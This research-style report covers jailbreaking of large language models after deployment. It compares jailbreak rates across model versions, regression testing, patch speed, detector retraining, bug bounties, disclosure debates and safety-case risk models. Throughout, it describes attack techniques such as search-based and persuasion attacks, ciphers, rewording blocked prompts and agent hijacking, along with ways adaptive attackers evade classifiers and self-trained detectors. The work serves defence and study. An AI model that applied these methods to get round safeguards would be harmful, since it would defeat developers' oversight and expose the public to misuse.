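The newest model, Fable 5.1, had the highest overall jailbreak rate, though Opus 4.8 did slightly worse when one or two judges' votes were enough to count an attempt as a jailbreak. Fable 5 was the hardest to jailbreak no matter how many judges had to agree.

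The comparison's main weakness is that Franco changed the attacker. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1 some months later. The higher success rate could therefore partly reflect a better attacker. Success rose much more for persuasion than for search, and Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised both by a similar amount. But a better attacker may help persuasion more, because a search can retry after a poor first prompt, while a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes it.

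Franco's second argument is stronger. TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1, and a better attacker wouldn't lower that rate. Fable 5.1 therefore probably differs from Fable 5 in ways that helped it resist attacks on some subjects. It is still uncertain how much worse Fable 5.1 is at resisting persuasion. Franco could find out by attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker, but hasn't done so.

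The most resistant model also depends on the subject. Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 9.24% for cybersecurity, compared with about 1% or less for the two Fable models. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because each of Franco's attacks only had to get one answer.

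The study comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, whose AI security laboratory Franco heads. The study describes itself as independent of Anthropic but doesn't identify who funded it. The laboratory also developed HackAgent, the attack software used in the study, so it has some interest in showing that the software works. No one has systematically checked the panel's verdicts against human judgments.

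### Why a newer model might be easier to jailbreak

One possible cause is a change in training. Xu and colleagues found in an experiment that extra safety training can make a small model much harder to jailbreak. They hypothesize that the strongest models improved because of training that teaches a model to reason about safety rules, more testing before release and several layers of safeguards, but they didn't test these factors separately. However, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites earlier research which found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety more in some subjects than in others. This might have happened to Gemma 3 or Fable 5.1, but only Google and Anthropic have the training records needed to check.

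Mitra's preferred explanation for Gemma 3's vulnerability to jailbreaks is that it was the first Gemma model to accept images. Adding image input required large changes to the model, which may have disrupted its safety training on text. The timing fits, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest to jailbreak, so image input alone can't be the cause. Google could test the explanation by training two versions of the same model, one with image input and one without, and trying to jailbreak both.

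Looser blocking is a better-supported explanation for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 returned nothing to almost half of the attacks, so those attacks failed. Fable 5.1 replied more often, which gave attacks more chances to succeed. Among attempts that received a reply, TAP succeeded 9.74% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.07% on Fable 5.1, so more frequent replies could explain much of its increase. They could not explain the increase for persuasion, which was still nearly 14 times as successful on Fable 5.1 when only attempts that received a reply were counted.

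Comparing only the replies is an imperfect test, because the models replied to different prompts. If Fable 5 refused the most dangerous requests, the ones it answered were probably easier to answer safely. It is also unknown whether the model itself or an outer safeguard caused the empty replies. Anthropic may have loosened its blocking because customers complained about false alarms, such as those from the classifier it added after Fable 5's suspension, though that motive is a guess. Ford and colleagues also found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, but did not establish why.

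Greater ability can also make a model easier to attack, as it did with requests translated into Zulu. In tests by Xu and colleagues, requests written in cipher succeeded on 9.5% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and 42.5% with the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But they succeeded on only 0.5% with o1-mini, so a developer can make a model more capable without adding this weakness.

On average, more capable models seem to resist jailbreaks better. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak, except for four early Llama models that resisted better than their capability predicted. This correlation may arise because the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety. More capable attackers also succeeded more often, so an unchanged model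 can become easier to jailbreak as attackers get more capable models.

### What a developer should retest

An update can restore an old weakness, so the developer should keep a fixed collection of past attacks and replay it on every new version. It should include plain harmful requests, since Gemma 3 answered more of these too. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a new one. For the fixed set, it defines a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed:

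D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request from the set, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the kinds of outcome from the two versions, such as an answer or a refusal. Suppose the old version answers 20 of 100 harmful requests. The new version refuses 10 of those but answers 10 that the old one refused. Both versions answer 20% of the requests, but D is 20% because the outcome changed for 20 of them. The developer can then inspect those 20 and find the 10 new failures. D doesn't count answers that have become more dangerous, so somebody also has to score the content.

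A fixed set of jailbreak prompts becomes less informative with time. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, warns that updated models can be only "seemingly safe" because developers have blocked the old prompts or trained on them. Models can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems and found that jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the systems gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words. One possible reason is that they recognised the style of the prompt, as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did with DAN. Testing them on harmless requests in the same style would show whether they did.

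The developer therefore also has to search for new attacks on each new version, as Mitra did. It should run the same search on the previous version, with the same attacking model, number of attempts and judge, to avoid the uncertainty in Franco's comparison. It needs several runs per version to tell a real change from luck, and it should break the results down by subject, because Fable 5.1 improved on child safety while getting worse overall.

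Some of these tests are also necessary when the model stays the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that companies revise system prompts, connect new tools and add documents for the model to search, and that any of these changes can weaken a defence that worked at launch. A full search after every small change would take a lot of work, but replaying the fixed collection takes little enough to do each time.

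## How quickly can a developer block a published jailbreak?

A developer can ban an account or block a known phrase within hours, but improving a classifier usually takes days or weeks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, and that attacks requiring a new kind of defence take weeks to months. Companies have published few dated cases, and most of those concern software flaws. In the clearest jailbreak case, Amazon's technique for jailbreaking Claude Fable 5, the new classifier went into service 19 days after the US government's directive.

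### From report to fix

The developer first has to notice the jailbreak. Classifiers that screen conversations as they happen have to be fast, so Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful ones on past conversations. Published response times start when somebody reports the jailbreak, so they leave out the time people spent using it before the developer knew about it.

Staff then have to reproduce the jailbreak, which can take many attempts. If a prompt works 5% of the time, they need 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. They also have to find out which layer failed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes gaps in the company's product configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Training a better classifier wouldn't close such a gap, because the classifier may never receive the text.

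Anthropic next judges how serious the jailbreak is. It considers how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it preserves the model's abilities, how many kinds of request it works for, what each possible fix would cost, and how the fix would affect ordinary users. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. In June 2026 it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

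Once staff have chosen a fix, they have to check how many harmless requests it blocks. On a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly block 1,000 of them. A developer in a hurry may accept more false alarms for a while, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 returned with a classifier that interrupted more routine coding.

Making a classifier more precise can take longer than making it strict. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model instead. Relaxing this took several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the classifier's written rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The update of 7 August, about two months after launch, cut the number of biology requests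 sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

After deploying a fix, the developer has to test it on variants of the jailbreak, because users will rewrite a prompt that stops working. In 2023, simple paraphrases got past OpenAI's fix for GPT-3.5. The original technique may also still work occasionally. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with Amazon's technique. If 1% got through and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. However, Anthropic says the answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker, and dozens of blocked requests from one account would be conspicuous.

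### What each fix misses

| Fix | Likely speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Hours or less, once the developer has identified the user | New accounts and everyone else who has the prompt |
| Filter rule | Hours | Rewritten prompts |
| System-prompt change | Hours | Jailbreaks that override the instructions, and API customers who write their own system prompt |
| Classifier update | Often 1 to 10 days, by Anthropic's estimate | Unfamiliar techniques |
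| Retraining the main model | Weeks to months | Older snapshots, downloaded copies and new attacks |

Account bans work best against someone who is still developing a jailbreak. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI switched off its account bans so that the testers could continue. By the end of the testing, AISI could find a universal jailbreak only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. Someone who copies a finished prompt needs far fewer attempts and may get an answer before the company reacts.

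A filter rule matches particular words or patterns, so it is quick to write but easy to avoid. A new instruction in the system prompt can cover more variants, but it depends on the main model following it, and many jailbreaks get the model to ignore its instructions.

A classifier can learn to recognise many versions of an attack, and companies can train one without collecting thousands of real jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote rules about allowed and forbidden content and used them to generate artificial training examples, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The first version of the classifiers reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. Staff can respond to a new attack by changing the rules or adding examples, then retraining the classifier.

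Retraining the main model can remove more of the underlying weakness, but it is the slowest fix. If a jailbreak is already public, the developer will usually need a faster fix in the meantime.

### Documented response times

In the fastest documented fix, OpenAI repaired two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from CAISI, the US government's testing body. ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer for its user. CAISI researchers found the flaws in July 2025 and combined them with text that hijacks the agent. Their attack worked about half the time, and it could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

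| Problem | Reported or known | Fixed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | July 2025 | Within one business day |
| Aurascape's flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode | 4 August 2025 | By about 18 August 2025 | Within two weeks |
| Zenity's "AgentForger" flaw | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days |
| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | At least 19 days |

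Only the last row is clearly about a jailbreak in the sense used here. Aurascape, a security company, found a way to manipulate the temporary computer that ChatGPT used in agent mode, which could have let users bypass safeguards. Zenity's flaw, as SecurityWeek describes it, let an attacker email orders to a hidden agent with access to a user's connected services. Engineers can often repair such flaws by changing a piece of code or a permission. A jailbreak that works through ordinary wording may have no single cause to repair, so the one-day fix is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could block one.

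The Fable 5 interval is also hard to interpret. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about its finding before the directive, so Anthropic may have had more than 19 days. But the classifier may have been ready well before 1 July, because the model couldn't return until the government lifted its export controls. Anthropic also had an unusually strong incentive to hurry, since every user had lost access.

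Nineteen days is longer than the 1 to 10 days Anthropic estimated in 2025, but it doesn't contradict that estimate. Anthropic said only that adjustments to existing classifiers could often be made that fast. The estimate also concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmless requests are easier to distinguish from harmful ones than in cybersecurity.

Some fixes have no public response time because developers make them before launch. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates attacked ChatGPT Agent's safeguards 110 times, and 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. Testers also found seven universal exploits. OpenAI deployed fixes before the release. From May to August 2025, its staff met AISI's testers about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. The reports led OpenAI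 to change the product's code, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say how long each change took.

### Learning from a single example

In late 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested how much a defence could learn from one observed jailbreak. *Rapid Response* argued that developers should assume somebody will break their safeguards and should prepare to react quickly. By then, attackers had publicly broken some new defences within hours of release.

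The researchers chose six kinds of attack, including ciphers, conversations that escalate gradually and long lists of examples. They gave the defender one successful jailbreak of each kind. In a step the researchers call proliferation, a language model summarised how each example worked and then wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack. The researchers used these jailbreaks and some harmless requests to build five defences for three models, including GPT-4o.

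The best defence, a retrained input classifier, reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. An altered attack used the same basic technique in a form the defender hadn't seen, such as Morse code when the defender had seen a simple letter-substitution cipher. If an attack originally worked on 60% of requests, the similar version would then work on about 0.25% and the altered one on just under 4%.

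When retrained on only the observed jailbreaks, the classifier let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over similar and altered ones. Adding all the generated examples reduced that to about 1.3%. The classifier blocked few additional harmless requests because the researchers adjusted its threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

Filter rules reduced the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks. Peng and colleagues also tried adding a defensive text to the end of each user's prompt. Without generated examples, this worked better than filter rules or the retrained classifier, but adding such examples hardly improved it. A developer could therefore add a defensive text on the first day and replace it when a better classifier is ready.

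The experiment measured how well a defence learns. It did not include the time a company needs to notice the jailbreak, get approval and deploy the fix. The researchers also assumed that the developer can recognise harmful answers after sending them. They chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until it works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response system works might design attacks to evade it.

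Later work supports using rapid response against known jailbreak techniques, but shows that new ones can still succeed. Anthropic made rapid response part of its official safeguards in 2025, and its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked nearly all uses of the technique it was trained to stop. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards after each round of AISI's testing, but AISI found new universal jailbreaks in the next round.

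### Retraining a detector every week

Peng and colleagues gave their defender confirmed examples of each attack. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet and colleagues asked whether a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks without anyone identifying them for it. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023.

About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing platforms. For the other 3,000, the researchers simulated daily use by drawing ten prompts per day from JailbreakChat. They chose about half in proportion to total votes, because a novice might pick a famous prompt, and the rest in proportion to how quickly votes were rising, because experienced users tend to follow the latest discoveries. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among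 these requests and relabelled them.

The researchers trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell jailbreaks from harmless requests. Without further training, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, as people used prompts that looked less and less like those in its training data.

They then retrained the detector every week, adding the week's new prompts to its training data with the labels the detector had given them. Over the whole test period, this reduced the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct human labels gave the same result.

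Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector could still recognise most of the next week's prompts, and training on their wording helped it recognise the next small change. However, the method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that started with one week of that data instead of a month caught 98.0% of jailbreaks with no retraining but 97.5% with weekly self-training, probably because it learned from its own labelling mistakes.

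The main limitation is that the researchers assumed attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt their prompts to it. A determined attacker would try different versions of a prompt until one got through. Because the detector would have labeled that version harmless, it could learn to let similar prompts through at the next retraining.

The test was also easier than detecting jailbreaks on a real service, in two ways. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from only 76 exploits, so each exploit appeared about 40 times on average, with different harmful questions attached. Jailbreaks also made up about one in six prompts in the data. If they made up one in 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms for every real jailbreak, and most of the jailbreak labels used to train the detector would be wrong. A company could reduce this problem by having people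 check the prompts labelled as jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues developed another method, called active monitoring, for jailbreaks that look unlike any earlier one. It works in four steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answers and selects conversations with harmful ones.
2. A language model separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request.
3. The system combines the exploit with ten other known harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
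4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the exploit a jailbreak.

The different kinds of harm matter because some prompts produce the same harmful story regardless of the request inserted into them. Such a prompt would give ten harmful answers of one kind, so the system wouldn't mistake it for a reusable exploit.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The self-training detector was more accurate on this data, but much worse on two automated attack methods that were absent from it. Of the prompts from these methods that produced harmful answers, the self-training detector caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%.

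Active monitoring is better suited to noticing new jailbreaks than to blocking them. It can only start after the model has given a harmful answer, and ten false alarms per thousand harmless requests would be too many for automatic blocking on most services. Analysts could review what it flags and add the real jailbreaks to the other detector's training data.

### How developers hear about jailbreaks

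Companies also pay people to find jailbreaks, mainly ones that get models to help with biological weapons. The payments have risen as safeguards have improved. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and later up to $25,000, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Accepted applicants are invited through HackerOne, which runs such programmes, and get free access to a model with Anthropic's latest safeguards.

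OpenAI has run a series of similar programmes:

| OpenAI programme | Task | Top payment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | One prompt for ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt for five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| GPT-5.6 and later models, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak for a set biology challenge | $50,000 |

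OpenAI's 2025 programmes also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts (OpenAI, 2025). In July 2026, OpenAI turned these separate contests into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). This should help it block jailbreaks sooner, because the earlier contests could start long after a model's release. Testing in the GPT-5 contest began on 16 September 2025, 40 days after the model came out (*GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). Security firms had announced their first jailbreaks of GPT-5 within a day of its release.

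Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first bounty for a prototype of its classifiers had 183 active participants, and none of them found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic then ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about dangerous chemistry. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and $55,000 in payments to four teams, one of which passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that those who answered all eight questions took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

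If a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, the current maximum payment of $35,000 works out to $700 an hour, but only for people who succeed. Whether this is enough depends on what else a finder could do with the jailbreak, and nobody has published reliable black-market prices. Bansal's blog post, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that participants in an external bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. We found no published count of successful submissions to OpenAI's programmes. The higher payment in 2026 could mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, that too few people were applying, or that OpenAI considered the newer models more dangerous.

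Government testers find jailbreaks that ordinary bounty hunters might miss, because developers give them more information and access. AISI's director writes in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes an automated system, built by the government testers, that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal. Anthropic then used the result to strengthen its safeguards.

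People outside these programmes can report a jailbreak privately. Anthropic excludes attacks on its models from its ordinary security-reporting policy but gives a separate address for jailbreaks. Since mid-2026 it has also accepted reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. It pays outside companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. When somebody posts a working prompt on X or Reddit, both the developer and the public can see it for free.

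### Publish at once, or report privately?

The best argument for publishing a jailbreak at once is that private reports can fail. Pliny reportedly started publishing after several companies ignored his warnings, and SpaceXAI answered Barton-Cooper's report of a universal jailbreak with an automated message. A public post puts pressure on the company and lets outsiders test both the jailbreak and the fix.

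Publishing a jailbreak also alerts other developers. The same text can jailbreak models from several companies, but someone who reports it to one company under a non-disclosure agreement usually can't tell the others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, covers all prompts, answers and findings with such an agreement. A competitor with the same weakness may therefore remain vulnerable for months after someone else has found a fix.

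Pliny also argues that the safeguards themselves create a false sense of security and hinder researchers who need offensive techniques for defensive work, according to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits*. If he is right, a public jailbreak corrects a misleading impression. But that requires only evidence that the safeguards failed, which he could provide by demonstrating the jailbreak to a trusted tester without publishing the prompt.

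Publication gives attackers a working method before the developer has a fix. Attackers could have up to ten days to use it even in simple cases, by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic's severity scale therefore scores public techniques higher than confidential ones. Publication is riskier still for open-weight models, because the developer can't patch copies people have downloaded.

A developer can build a defence against a jailbreak without it being published. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each attack to make it succeed far less often, and whoever finds an attack could send that example privately. Publishing the exact prompt mainly helps people who couldn't have written it themselves.

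The harm an attacker can do in those days depends on the subject. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological or chemical weapon, so a jailbreak that stops working after a week might be of limited use. But it acknowledges that somebody might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help. Peng and colleagues warn that a fast response may not be enough if a single answer can cause serious harm. Stolen passwords and working malware also remain useful after the developer blocks the jailbreak.

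Software companies have faced the same dispute for decades. In its July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic agrees with the security community that responsible public disclosure of software flaws is good on balance, because it helps defenders more than attackers. That view is hard to reconcile with its bounty terms, which forbid participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without its permission. One possible defence of the terms is that variants of a blocked jailbreak may still work, whereas a software update can remove a flaw completely. But this would justify secrecy only while those variants remain dangerous, and the terms set no end date.

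Someone who finds a jailbreak could instead report it privately to every affected developer, wait for an agreed period, and then publish a description of the weakness without the full prompt. Outsiders would learn that the problem existed, and developers would have a reason to act before the deadline. In July 2026, Pliny announced a technique but withheld it, so outsiders can't check his claim and, unless he also reported it privately, developers don't know what to fix.

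A single deadline for every jailbreak would be hard to set. Anthropic estimates that ten days would often be enough to adjust a classifier, but that deadline would be far too short for developing a new kind of defence. Several months would allow for that work but would also let a company leave a simple problem unfixed for most of that time.

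## What should defence after launch assume?

A developer that launches a model should assume that somebody will soon publish a jailbreak for it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls jailbreaks "endemic" and says some universal ones are likely to exist for any model of this kind. Safety after launch then depends on how much effort a jailbreak takes, how much it helps an attacker and how soon it stops working.

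OpenAI applies this reasoning to biological weapons. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting help tailored to each step. Refusals, blocks and bans can interrupt that help many times. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, mainly about novices trying to produce a known pathogen.

The opposing view is that even one short-lived jailbreak may be enough to cause the gravest harms, so the release itself must wait. This is most convincing where a single answer, such as working malware, can do lasting damage. OpenAI acted on this view in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and that it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security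 rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

A developer that waits until no jailbreak exists will probably never release anything, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Waiting is workable only if the developer can specify how difficult jailbreaking must be before it releases the model.

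### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could set such a standard. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The paper's example involves an imaginary developer and a novice attacker who has little relevant experience, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

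Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. A paid red team (people who attack a system to test it) then tries to get the answers. For each tester, the developer plots the hours spent evading safeguards against the number of requests answered. An answer that is less helpful than the unprotected model's can get partial credit.

The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds hours to their recorded time. Another team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts.

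The next step converts those hours into risk:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p_post(t) is the chance of success after time t with the protected model. The developer repeats the calculation for a world without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

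The red team's results enter through another equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker makes Q requests per day and has received r answers so far. E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get those answers, and p_pre is the chance of success with an unprotected model. The r answers help the attacker as much as they would without safeguards, but they take longer to get, and some attackers give up in the meantime.

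The imaginary developer collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, and retrains the main model and the classifiers every 24 hours. This patching cycle affects E(r). During red-team tests, the developer also patches whenever a tester has obtained three answers, because its experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three per day.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers. At three per day, an unprotected model would provide them in 20 days. If each jailbreak is patched after three answers and the attacker has to find a new one, the 60 answers require 20 jailbreaks. AISI's expert needed roughly seven hours to jailbreak the better-defended of two models. At that rate, 20 jailbreaks add 140 hours, or 17.5 eight-hour days. Without patching, one jailbreak would be enough for all 60 answers and would add only seven hours.

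In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps testing after launch, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, if necessary by restricting access. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. The risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices need weeks or months to make use of the AI model's help, so a one-month response would be fast enough. But they describe the month as arbitrary and their simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so a real developer can't assume that it has three months.

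### What rewording and reuse do to the argument

An attacker needs much less time if they can reword a blocked jailbreak, as researchers did with DAN-style prompts on GPT-3.5. If the attacker in the example needs seven hours for the first jailbreak and 20 minutes for each of 19 rewrites, the total falls from 140 hours to about 13.

To test this, Clymer and colleagues suggest that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer could edit it into several variants, give them to different testers and see how well patching works against them. The result depends on the variants, because real attackers may think of changes that the developer didn't. In similar tests on Astra, OpenAI found that systematic variations of established attacks produced no working exploits on its benchmark. Rewording may therefore be less effective against the best-defended models of 2026 than it was against GPT-3.5, although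 OpenAI did its own testing and also found new techniques that worked.

A daily patching schedule is optimistic, since Anthropic estimates that adjusting a classifier alone takes 1 to 10 days. Daily patches also can't stop a jailbreak the developer doesn't know about, such as one shared in a private chat group.

The risk model treats attempts as independent, but once somebody publishes a prompt, jailbreaking becomes easier for everyone on the same day. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to cause harm, but publicity could attract more of them. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for reuse by letting the red team search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. Reuse matters from launch day, since jailbreakers such as Pliny try old approaches on new models.

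The limit of three useful answers per day may also be wrong. An attacker who expects the developer to block a jailbreak tomorrow has good reason to ask all 60 questions tonight. Asking early would work poorly for laboratory problems that haven't happened yet, but better for questions the attacker can plan in advance.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few answers can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Their method therefore doesn't address the argument for delaying release in those cases.

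### An illustrative exposure calculation

The following figures are invented, except for a few earlier estimates, and show only how the quantities interact. Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak 4 hours after launch and the developer blocks it 24 hours later. If no reworded copy ever works, the public has a working jailbreak for 24 of the 720 hours in the first 30 days.

Now suppose that a reworded copy works 6 hours after each fix, and the developer again needs 24 hours to block it. The public then has a working jailbreak for 576 hours. In the long run, the share of time with a working jailbreak is

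d ÷ (d + g)

where d is the time the developer needs for each fix and g is the time until a reworded copy works. With d at 24 hours and g at 6, the share is 80%.

| Case | Hours with a working public jailbreak in the first 30 days |
|---|---|
| Fixed after 24 hours, and no rewrite works | 24 |
| Fixed after 24 hours, but a rewrite works 6 hours after each fix | 576 |
| As above, but the first jailbreak appears a week after launch | 444 |
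| As above, but with the first jailbreak after 4 hours and each fix taking 12 hours | 480 |
| As above, but with fixes taking 24 hours and each holding for 12 hours | 480 |
| As above, but with each fix holding for 6 days | 120 |
| One fix after 10 days, and no rewrite works | 240 |

How long the public is exposed to working jailbreaks depends mostly on how long each fix holds compared with how long it takes to make. A single fix that takes ten days but stops every rewrite of a jailbreak leaves the public exposed for less than half as long as a series of daily fixes that each fail after six hours. The four hours before the first jailbreak hardly matter. Halving the repair time helps exactly as much as doubling the time a fix holds. But a developer that already repairs within a day can't get much faster, while a better fix might hold for weeks.

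The harm from a jailbreak depends on how often people misuse it and how severe the results are, as well as how many hours it works. If people use it to cause a particular serious harm at an average rate of λ times per hour, independently of one another, the chance that the harm happens at least once in W hours is 1 − e^(−λW). If λ is 0.001, the chance is 2.4% over 24 hours and 44% over 576 hours. A developer may reasonably accept a 2.4% chance that one person's savings are stolen while it works on lasting fixes. But a 2.4% chance of an epidemic may be far too high, in which case blocking the jailbreak within a day isn't a sufficient defence. The argument for delaying release is therefore strongest when one short period of access is enough to cause very large harm.

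### What each option changes

Longer testing before launch can delay the first jailbreak and make it harder to find. In the table, a week's delay removes 132 hours of exposure, but this matters less as the months pass. Testing is also likely to miss some jailbreaks. AISI's experts found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that this universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in long agent tasks. Pre-launch testing helps most when it leads the developer to fix a whole family of weaknesses or postpone the release.

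Staged access reduces λ because fewer people can use a jailbreak. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the US government. The government had asked for this limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Publishing a jailbreak at that stage would have helped almost nobody outside the group.

The preview ended with the general release in July, so its lasting value depends on what OpenAI learned from it. OpenAI planned to continue expert red-teaming and to find out how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work. The partners' ordinary use was probably a better test of false alarms than of jailbreaks, because trusted companies have little reason to attack the model. OpenAI objected to making such previews the long-term default because they keep its best tools from cyber defenders and others.

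OpenAI staged Astra's release in two ways. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the first stage, limited to selected organisations, was due to last only days. It could therefore delay widespread use of a jailbreak only briefly. The restriction on Astra's most advanced hacking abilities will last longer. Fortune (2026) reported that the few testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would admit more users once it was confident that Astra could help defenders with less potential for misuse.

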